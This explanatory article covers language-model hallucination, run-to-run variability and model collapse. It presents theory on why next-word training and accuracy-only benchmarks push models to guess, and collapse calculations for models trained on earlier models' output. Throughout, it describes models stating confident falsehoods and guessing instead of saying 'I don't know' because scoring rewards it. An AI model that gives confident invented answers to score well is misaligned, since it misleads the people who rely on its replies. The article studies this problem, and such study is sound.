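# Hallucination, run-to-run variability and model collapse in large language models, and their part in public misinformation

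## The three failures and how a model's error can reach the public

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Three of their failures can affect what the public believes. A model may state a falsehood with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. It may also give a different answer when asked the same question again, which is called run-to-run variability. Model collapse is a loss of accuracy or variety that can occur when each new generation of models trains on text that earlier generations wrote.

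Misinformation is false or misleading information in public circulation, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, though deliberate deception is usually called disinformation. None of the three failures is misinformation by itself, because a wrong answer on one person's screen has not yet reached the public. A model's error rate therefore does not measure how often its errors spread.

### How a model produces an answer

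Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. Kalai, the paper's first author, is a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The prompt told the model to give the day and month only if it knew them. It answered 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

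To produce such a reply, the software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are a single token, while text in other languages is split more. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) shows a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. The model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, so each draw constrains the ones after it. If the date splits into day, hyphen and month, the software might draw "03", then the hyphen, then "07".

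Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. The network gives each candidate token *w* a raw score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula that appears in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* course slides:

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}/T}}$$

Suppose that at temperature 1 the first token is "03" with probability 60%, "15" with 30% and "01" with 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, while raising it to 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer every time, though small numerical differences in the computation can still change it. Another common setting, top-p, restricts the random draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined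 probability reaches a chosen threshold.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each token that came next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The network picks up facts as a by-product, because having absorbed who wrote *A Room of One's Own* helps it predict the next word of a sentence about that book. It learns to answer questions in the same way. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the training text contains many questions followed by answers, so after "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the most likely next word is "Charles", and after that "Darwin". A question about someone's birthday likewise makes a date likely, even if the training text never gave that person's birthday,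 because the procedure has no step for looking the date up.

Developers then turn the pretrained model into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses, on people's preferences between responses, or on rewards for success at a task. At this stage a model can learn to abstain, or decline to answer, with a reply such as "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts replies to a question with one right answer into correct answers, errors and abstentions. How readily a model abstains depends a good deal on how its developers score abstentions.

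Many assistants use retrieval, in which software looks up documents, usually by web search, and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. A page giving Kalai's birthday would make the correct date by far the most likely continuation. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval as a change in what the model can see. It adds that even with perfect retrieval, a model may misread a document or fail to resolve a conflict between the document and what it learned in pretraining.

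### Three failures on three time scales

Each of the three dates was a hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood stated confidently. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same sense. "Confidently" describes the wording, not a state of mind. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. By that rule, "15 June" is a hallucination, while "perhaps 15 June, but I am not sure" is not, because it gives the reader a cue to check.

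"Falsehood" also needs a standard to judge output against. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general questions might not, because it is true. Early work on machine translation and summarisation judged output against the source text, so a true statement could count against a model if the source did not support it. For misinformation, the relevant standard is whether a statement is true of the world, and a document can serve as that standard only where it is accurate.

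Unlike a hallucination, which occurs within a single answer, run-to-run variability appears only when someone repeats a question and compares the answers. At most one of the three birthdays could have been right, so the disagreement alone showed that the model had erred. Agreement would not have shown that the date was right, since a model can repeat the same wrong date every time. Some differences are not errors, because two answers may say the same thing in other words. Variability also means that two people who ask the same question may get different information, and that a correct answer in testing does not guarantee that a user will get one later.

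Model collapse takes longer, because it develops across successive models. It involves synthetic data, which is training data that comes from a model rather than from people or measurement. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a loop in which a first model trains on real data, a second trains on the first's output, a third trains on the second's, and so on. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguished two phases. In early collapse, the models lose the tails of the original data, meaning its rare items. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. For example, a birthday that appears on one obscure page belongs to the tail. If the first model never writes it down, a second model trained only on the first's output has no way to recover it.

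Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature, some of which conflict. Some definitions count any loss of performance on real data, while others require a loss that grows without limit. Others concern the disappearance of variety or the appearance of material that the real data never contained. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. The result also depends heavily on whether each generation trains only on new synthetic data (replace) or on all earlier data, real and synthetic, together (accumulate).

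### Neighbouring errors, and the quarrel over the word

A model can also give a wrong answer by faithfully copying a wrong source. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes how in February 2025 AI Overview, the summary feature in Google's search engine, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. Shao classes this as a hallucination, and it looks like one to the reader, but it has a different cause and remedy. The search system could have avoided the mistake by passing over the page, whereas an invented birthday has no source page to exclude. Kalai and colleagues treat copied errors separately, as "garbage in, garbage out", and their theory concerns the errors that would remain if the training text contained no falsehoods.

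Stale information was once true but is now out of date. A model's training text stops at a cut-off date, so a model without retrieval may keep naming an office-holder who has since left. A search usually corrects this. If the same model invents the result of an election held after its cut-off, it is hallucinating, because no source ever gave that result.

A lie requires an intention to deceive, but Shao argues that hallucinations arise without beliefs or communicative goals. Bluffing is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for a wrong internal picture of the world. They exclude what they call incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but training or instructions have pushed it to sound confident anyway. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist in large part because models have an incentive to guess, so the two groups would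 classify some of the same wrong answers differently. An observer who has only the answer probably could not tell which group was right about it, so the broader definition is more practical for tracing what reaches readers. When a person asks a model for a false news story, the model is following instructions. The person is the one lying, and the story becomes disinformation once it is published.

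The word "hallucination" has critics. In psychology it means a false perception, and Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, notes that no mental state or experience is so far known to correspond to a model's false output. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) lists the word's advantages: it does not suggest that models have senses, it is more considerate of people with mental illness, and it signals an absence of malice. But it is also borrowed from psychiatry, and researchers have not agreed on its meaning either. Kim and colleagues apply it to confident errors that persist however the question is reworded or the settings are changed. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language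 Models* ties it to arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers to the same question. A model that gave 15 June every time, however the question was worded, would confabulate in the first sense but hardly in the second. Liu and colleagues consider "hallucination" too entrenched to replace.

### From one wrong answer to public belief

Shao defines misinformation broadly, as content that contradicts the best available evidence, so a wrong birthday counts as soon as it appears. Under the narrower definition, it counts only once it circulates publicly, which takes several more steps. Suppose a student writing a profile of Kalai asks an assistant for the date, and the model produces "15 June". The student believes it and puts it in a draft. An editor publishes the profile, where other readers find it, as do search systems and companies that gather training text. Shao uses two terms from communication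 research for the two halves of this sequence. Supply covers how the false message arises, and demand covers how people interpret it and react.

The error can stop at any point. The student may know better, or check, or never use the date. If one error in ten survived each of the four steps after the first (again an invented figure), ten thousand wrong answers would lead to one published falsehood. A model's error rate is therefore a poor guide to public misinformation until someone has measured the other steps, and even a low rate can matter when many people ask the model questions. An error can also take a shorter route than the student's, as when a website publishes model output automatically, without anyone having to believe it first.

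Once the profile is online, the date can return to models in two ways. An assistant with retrieval may find the page the same week and repeat the date with a citation, which makes it look better founded than it is. A later model may also absorb the date in pretraining. Shao connects this second route to model collapse, and the two overlap, but one false page in the training text only creates a risk that a model will copy the error. Collapse changes what successive models can produce, and it could occur even if every synthetic sentence were true, because rare facts could still be lost.

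No single kind of study follows an error along the whole path. The evidence comes in pieces, each with its own blind spot.

| Step | Studies that test it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A model produces an error | Mathematical theory, controlled tests of models, and repeated runs of the same question | Whether people ask such questions in ordinary use |
| A person sees it | Audits, in which researchers question deployed assistants and grade the replies | Who else received the same reply, and what they made of it |
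| The person believes it | Experiments and surveys on belief, checking and trust | Whether people behave the same way outside a study |
| The person passes it on, and it reaches print or the web | Recorded cases from courts, research and reference works; measurements of AI text online | For cases, how many errors nobody caught; for measurements, how much of the text is false |
| Later models learn from it | Theory of collapse, and experiments that train models on other models' output | Whether developers train real models under those conditions |

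Run-to-run variability complicates the second row in particular. If auditors ask each question only once, they record one answer sampled from the model's probabilities, and the next person to ask may get a different one.

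## Theory: why next-word training and accuracy scores produce false answers

The most developed theory of why language models produce false statements comes from Kalai and colleagues, who released it as a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. Their theorem about pretraining shows that a model which matches its training text well must produce some falsehoods, even if the text contains none. They also argue that post-training does not remove these falsehoods because the tests developers use to compare models create an incentive to guess, giving credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". A proof can establish the theorem, given its assumptions, but the argument about incentives also depends on what AI companies do.

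### From writing text to judging it

Some models never err, so no theorem can prove that every model must. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites passages from an error-free training text. A model that perfectly reproduced the probabilities of its source would not err either, but it would need an impossibly large amount of text. The theorem therefore concerns a model that achieves the goal of pretraining, which is to match the source's probabilities as well as a finite amount of text allows.

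The proof compares writing with an easier task. Suppose a judge sees one plausible statement at a time and has only to say whether it is valid. Half of the statements come from the training text, so they are valid, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues call this the "is-it-valid" problem. Any language model can act as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a fixed threshold, and rejects it otherwise. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible errors. A model that judges badly in this test must also write badly, according to the inequality

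$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err with the subscript "iiv" is the share of statements it misclassifies as valid or erroneous. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ (delta) measures miscalibration, which is explained below.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the judging test. An error that the model wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, but its share of the test is half of 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the rate of writing errors as to the rate of misjudgements.

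The reasoning is less direct for valid statements that the model wrongly rejects. These make up some share of the training text, and if the model is calibrated, about the same share of its own output must fall below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of that output, because there are few of them and the model gives each a tiny probability, so the rest must be errors. The correction terms account for the approximations in this step: |V|/|E| is the most that valid statements could contribute below the threshold, and δ is the gap between the two shares.

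For a single birthday, the bound can be close to the true error rate. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model trained without the date, which spreads its answers evenly, gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half of the test. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, about 99.5%, and the true rate is 364/365, about 99.7%. But a true-or-false question has only one possible error, so |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

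### Why calibration matters

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires a much weaker condition, which involves only one threshold. δ is the difference between the share of the training text that the model rates above that threshold and the share of its own output that it rates above it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Pretraining minimises a loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the real text. If δ were not zero, the loss could be reduced by multiplying every above-threshold probability by the same factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. A large network should be able to learn this easy improvement. OpenAI found that GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training,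 which fits this account. But the measurements came from multiple-choice questions, where the model only had to pick a letter, so they do not directly test calibration in free text.

A calibrated model is not necessarily accurate, and miscalibration allows a model to avoid errors but does not by itself make it truthful. Suppose the training text gives a person's birthday but the model always replies "I don't know". Its δ is 1, so the bound no longer implies any errors, and the model makes none. A model that always replies "1 January" has almost the same δ but is nearly always wrong.

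### Deriving the singleton rate

The theorem becomes more concrete for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help anyone work out someone else's.

If the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, the singleton rate is 20%. If one statement is removed at random, there is a one in five chance that it was among those 200 and that the other 999 therefore don't give that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source should behave much like the removed one, so about one new statement in five will concern a person whose birthday is not in the training text. Alan Turing devised this estimate of what a sample leaves out, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

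A calibrated model gives birthdays in the same proportions as its source, so about a fifth of them will belong to people missing from its training text. It has to guess those dates, and 364 guesses in 365 are wrong, so its overall error rate is about 19.9%. Kalai and colleagues use this reasoning in their example, in which a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in its training text. The errors fall on the missing people, not on the 200 who appear once, whose dates the model may have memorised perfectly. The number of people who appear once indicates how many others are missing.

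The formal version holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min|E|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N allows for chance in the sample and shrinks slowly as N grows. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million. It also assumes that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, so users who ask mostly about celebrities would see fewer errors.

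Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model learns to abstain at the rate found in that text, but the people who wrote it abstained when they did not know the answer, regardless of what the model has seen.

Nearly all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate it implies. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

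References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Kalai and Vempala (2023) presented an earlier version, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They noted that publications usually appear in several places, such as CVs and indexes. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references were already notorious. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because a network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also attribute miscounted letters to "poor models". Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because it received the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. The explanation for references is plausible, but it doesn't predict an error rate. This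 limits its use in studying misinformation, since false references are a well-documented way for model errors to enter public records.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton result on models small enough to control. They first trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts such as an actor, a title and a year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is half of what you would expect from the singleton rate alone, but the bound allows it because miscalibration also rose.

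They then trained small neural language models on invented biographies and deliberately worsened their calibration by repeating some examples. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40%. But in two GPT-2 models, whose architecture is closer to that of today's assistants, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition cut them by 8–10%. The direction of these results supports the theory, but the models were tiny by current standards and the facts were highly regular. The published paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", evidently Kalai and Vempala.

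### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* cautions against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because its result applies to calibrated models and post-training can make a model less calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that in the same mathematical framework, giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. A model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, because very few of the statements it has not seen are true and the framework gives it no way to tell which. More training data does not help as long as the model keeps innovating.

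The weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly state a sum it has never read. The framework also defines a "fact" as any statement the source could have produced. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework contains no notion of meaning, and they suggest that feedback on whether outputs are correct could reduce hallucination while innovation continues. When they trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, innovation and hallucination rose together, but the judges assessed only whether each output could pass as a review, not whether it was factually true.

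A broader claim comes from computability theory, the study of what any computer program can and cannot do. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a method called diagonalisation. The method numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's reply, and so on. In that world, every model is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question n instead differs from the replies of all models from 1 to n, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

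The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on ordinary questions. It defines the correct answers so that the models will get them wrong, and ordinary facts, such as a person's birthday, don't arise that way. Xu and colleagues note that their analysis excludes hallucinations on problems within a model's computational reach, which include nearly everything a newspaper reader might ask. The real tasks they name are mostly hard problems in logic and mathematics.

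Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, objected that an infinite number of failures can still be extremely rare. An assistant that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but almost no user would notice. They proved that, with a suitable algorithm and enough good training data, the probability of an error can be brought as close to zero as desired. They concluded that when a model fails, developers should blame the data or the algorithm, not a law of computation. This result depends heavily on what counts as enough data. For arbitrary facts, it would presumably take text that covers nearly everything people ask about, and the singleton rate measures how far a real training text falls short of that. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) still makes the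 stronger claim that some baseline rate of hallucination is guaranteed.

The simplest reply is that a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it says "I don't know" to everything it can't look up or calculate, so it never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues also accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates. But the calculator program is nearly useless as an assistant, and the mathematics makes false answers hard to avoid for a model that answers most of what people ask. The number of false answers users get therefore depends on how often the model abstains.

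### How accuracy scores reward guessing

According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training has only partly taught models to abstain because most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, score abstention the same as a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0.

Take a model that has a 30% chance of being right. If it guesses, it can expect 0.3 points, and if it abstains it gets nothing, so it should guess. The same is true at a chance of 1 in 365. Now suppose that each error costs 3 points. Guessing brings 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3, an expected loss of 1.8 points, and abstaining is clearly better. In general, if an error costs L points, a guess pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

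$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 makes the threshold 50%, a penalty of 3 makes it 75%, and a penalty of 9 makes it 90%. (The preprint pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which is a slip.)

The arithmetic is undisputed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* pointed out when the preprint appeared that it was not new, and Kalai and colleagues themselves trace penalties for errors back to work from 1970. Their contribution is to show how common the problem is. They examined ten influential benchmarks from four public leaderboards, including tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 for failing to help, while a fair answer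 with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

Ranking models by accuracy can favor a model that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, but if each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

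### Open rubrics and the SimpleQA experiment

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for the load limit of a lift could be dangerous. A model cannot adjust its caution to a penalty it has not been given. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule. For example, a question might include the rule that a wrong answer loses a point and an instruction to abstain if the model is less than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want developers of existing benchmarks to adopt this format, since separate hallucination tests attract little attention.

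They tried the idea in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question with and without a simple safeguard, which had it write two independent answers and then judge whether they agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. (A later section covers the literature on comparing repeated answers.) The table shows each model's average score per question, without the safeguard and then with it.

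| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

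The column with no penalty and no stated rule shows ordinary accuracy, and it contains the best evidence for the incentive argument. The safeguard cut false answers in all four models but lowered their accuracy by 3 to 13 points out of 100, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

The case for stating the rule is weaker than it appears from the table. When the question told the models that errors carried no penalty, they had no reason to abstain, so the researchers changed the safeguard to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column therefore show a slight benefit from choosing between two attempts, not from abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard improved the scores whether or not the question stated the rule, so the penalty alone was enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the rule did make the models more careful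 before any safeguard was applied. GPT-5, for instance, rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But they were still not careful enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, and a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised. They used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the scores are not a fair comparison of the models. They also concede that real users rarely state how sure they want an assistant to be, which makes ordinary questions more realistic than open-rubric ones. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves no category for a hedge such as "I would guess", which may be the most useful reply in many conversations.

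### Whether scores drive what developers do

The experiment shows what a developer guided by scores would choose, but there is little evidence that real developers choose that way. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI report results on many of the same benchmarks when they release models. This shows that companies advertise accuracy, but they could base their decisions on other measures.

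Some of the paper's own examples count against its argument, because they show that at least some developers already look beyond accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

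The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that rewards during training change how readily a model guesses. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers varied the reward for "I don't know" during post-training. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But developers set these rewards themselves, so a company can reward its model for abstaining regardless of what public leaderboards measure, and accept a lower rank on them.

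Three of the *Nature* article's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and an explanation centred on shared benchmarks puts less responsibility on the companies that train the models. That is no reason to dismiss the explanation, but a rival one would fit the same facts. Companies may favour models that guess because customers dislike being refused an answer. Distinguishing between the two would require internal records of which candidate models a company rejected and why, which the article does not include.

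### Assistants that search

Most of the theory describes a model answering from memory, but many assistants now search the web first. The singleton bound assumes that the model has only its training examples, so it does not apply once a search has found a page with the right birthday. Kalai and Vempala noted early on that their analysis justifies having a model consult a database of facts, even one built only from its training text. Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem does not cover models with access to outside knowledge. Kalai and colleagues say that the general inequality still holds for an assistant with retrieval, but the bound is weak when the retrieved page lets the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

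Kalai and colleagues expect that accuracy will never reach 100%, however good search becomes, because some facts are on no web page and some questions have no answer. When a search fails, accuracy scoring still gives an assistant an incentive to invent a date rather than admit that it found nothing.

The theory largely does not cover two kinds of error, misreading a retrieved page and faithfully copying a false one. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must misread a page, because software could in principle check each answer against the page and discard any that disagree with it. These two errors may well matter most for an assistant that answers questions about the news by searching, and only measurement can show how common they are.

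## Theory: what happens when models learn from models

The theory of hallucination concerns the errors of one model trained on a given text. If earlier models wrote part of that text, errors can also build up from one generation of models to the next. Researchers have studied this build-up in models far simpler than a chatbot, such as a table of frequencies, a bell curve or a straight line, because they can calculate how these change over hundreds of generations. Some prove that collapse is certain and others that it is easy to avoid, mostly because they make different assumptions about the data and define collapse differently.

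### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to three kinds of error. The main one is statistical error, which occurs because a model trains on a finite sample that leaves some things out by chance. Only unlimited data would remove this error.

Another error arises when a model cannot represent its data. If someone fits a single bell curve to the heights of a crowd of toddlers and adults, the curve will peak at a height that hardly anyone in the crowd has, however large the crowd is. On its own, this error occurs only once, because a second bell curve fitted to unlimited output from the first would match it exactly.

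The last kind of error comes from imperfect training, which may miss the best available fit even when data are plentiful. The three errors can partly cancel, but more often they add up. A more flexible model can reduce error by following the real data more closely, or increase it by reproducing chance patterns in its sample, which the next model then learns as if they were real.

Two small calculations show how statistical error alone can produce both phases that Shumailov and colleagues describe: the early loss of rare items and the late loss of nearly all variety.

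### A rare item

Suppose a particular fact makes up one in every 1,000 items of the real data, and a first model trains on 1,000 items drawn at random. The probability that the sample misses the fact altogether is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The model here is only a table of the frequencies in its sample. It gives a missing fact a probability of zero, so the fact cannot return while each model trains only on the previous one's output. A fact that appears in the first sample can still be lost in a later one. The overall chance of loss is about 53% by the second sample and 84% by the tenth. Shumailov and colleagues show that the probability of eventual loss is one minus the fact's original share, or 99.9% here. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, the fact displaces everything else.

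An item's average frequency stays the same from sample to sample, so the few items that survive must become more common. An item still present in the tenth sample appears there about six times on average. Likewise, a rare falsehood will probably vanish but has a small chance of becoming common.

A bigger sample can still miss the rarest items. An item that occurs once in a million has the same 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million. However large a body of text is, some of its facts appear only once, and these are the most likely to be lost.

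### A bell curve

The second calculation concerns a bell curve that each generation refits to 100 samples from the previous curve. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve under which the sample would have been most probable. Its estimate of the variance, which measures spread, is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean sits closer to the samples than the true centre does, so the estimate is too small by 1% on average. After *t* generations, the expected variance is

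$$E[\sigma_t^2] = 0.99^{\,t}\,\sigma_0^2$$

That is about 37% of the original after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500.

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1, because random changes multiply, so a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original. The variance shrinks in nearly every run, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average constant. With maximum likelihood, the same effect makes a typical run lose more variance than the average, leaving only about 13% after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by the probability that a single run goes wrong, because a developer trains one sequence of models and cannot average over thousands.

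Variance shrinks more slowly with more data. With a million samples per generation, it is expected to fall by one part in a million each generation. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that in the frequency-table model, too, the time until total collapse grows with the size of the dataset. Their calculation concerns the final stage, when only one item is left. The rarest items start to disappear in the first generation at any dataset size, so the calculation does not show that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some of the tail to disappear, though they do not know how much or how quickly.

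### Keeping the old data

Both calculations assume replacement, in which each generation discards all earlier data. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out what happens to a bell curve if the data accumulate instead, with *n* new samples joining the pool in every generation. The expected variance then settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

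With 100 samples per generation, 98.4% of the original variance remains, whereas replacing the data each generation would have reduced it to zero. The proportion of real data in the pool still falls towards zero, so this proportion alone does not determine the outcome.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent with many inputs, to noisy points. The first model is fitted to a batch of real data. Each later batch reuses the same inputs but takes its outputs from the latest fitted line, plus fresh noise. Let *w*ₙ be the coefficients of the *n*th line, and let *ε*ₙ be the shift in the coefficients that the noise in batch *n* would cause if that batch were the only data.

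Under replacement, each model inherits the previous line and adds a full shift. Under accumulation, the earlier batches together still give the previous line, and the new batch makes up only one part in *n* of the data, so the shift is *n* times smaller:

$$\text{replace: } w_n = w_{n-1} + \varepsilon_n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } w_n = w_{n-1} + \frac{\varepsilon_n}{n}$$

The shifts are independent, so their expected squares add up. If the first model's squared error is *c*, the errors after *n* generations are

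$$\text{replace: } c\,(1 + 1 + \dots + 1) = c\,n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } c\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < c\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The second sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many terms it has. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, but the error stays bounded because they keep training on the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues separated the two effects by considering a case in which each generation trains on a larger dataset than the last, but all of it comes from the latest model. The terms of the sum become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which have no finite total. The error is about five times the first model's after 100 generations and keeps growing.

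Although the error stays bounded, adding 99 synthetic batches to one real batch leaves it 63% higher than the first model's, whereas a hundred real batches would have cut it to about a hundredth of the first model's. Keeping old data also requires enough computing power to train on them. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a growing pool of data in which each model trained on a random subset of fixed size. The error usually levelled off, but at a higher level than when models trained on the whole pool.

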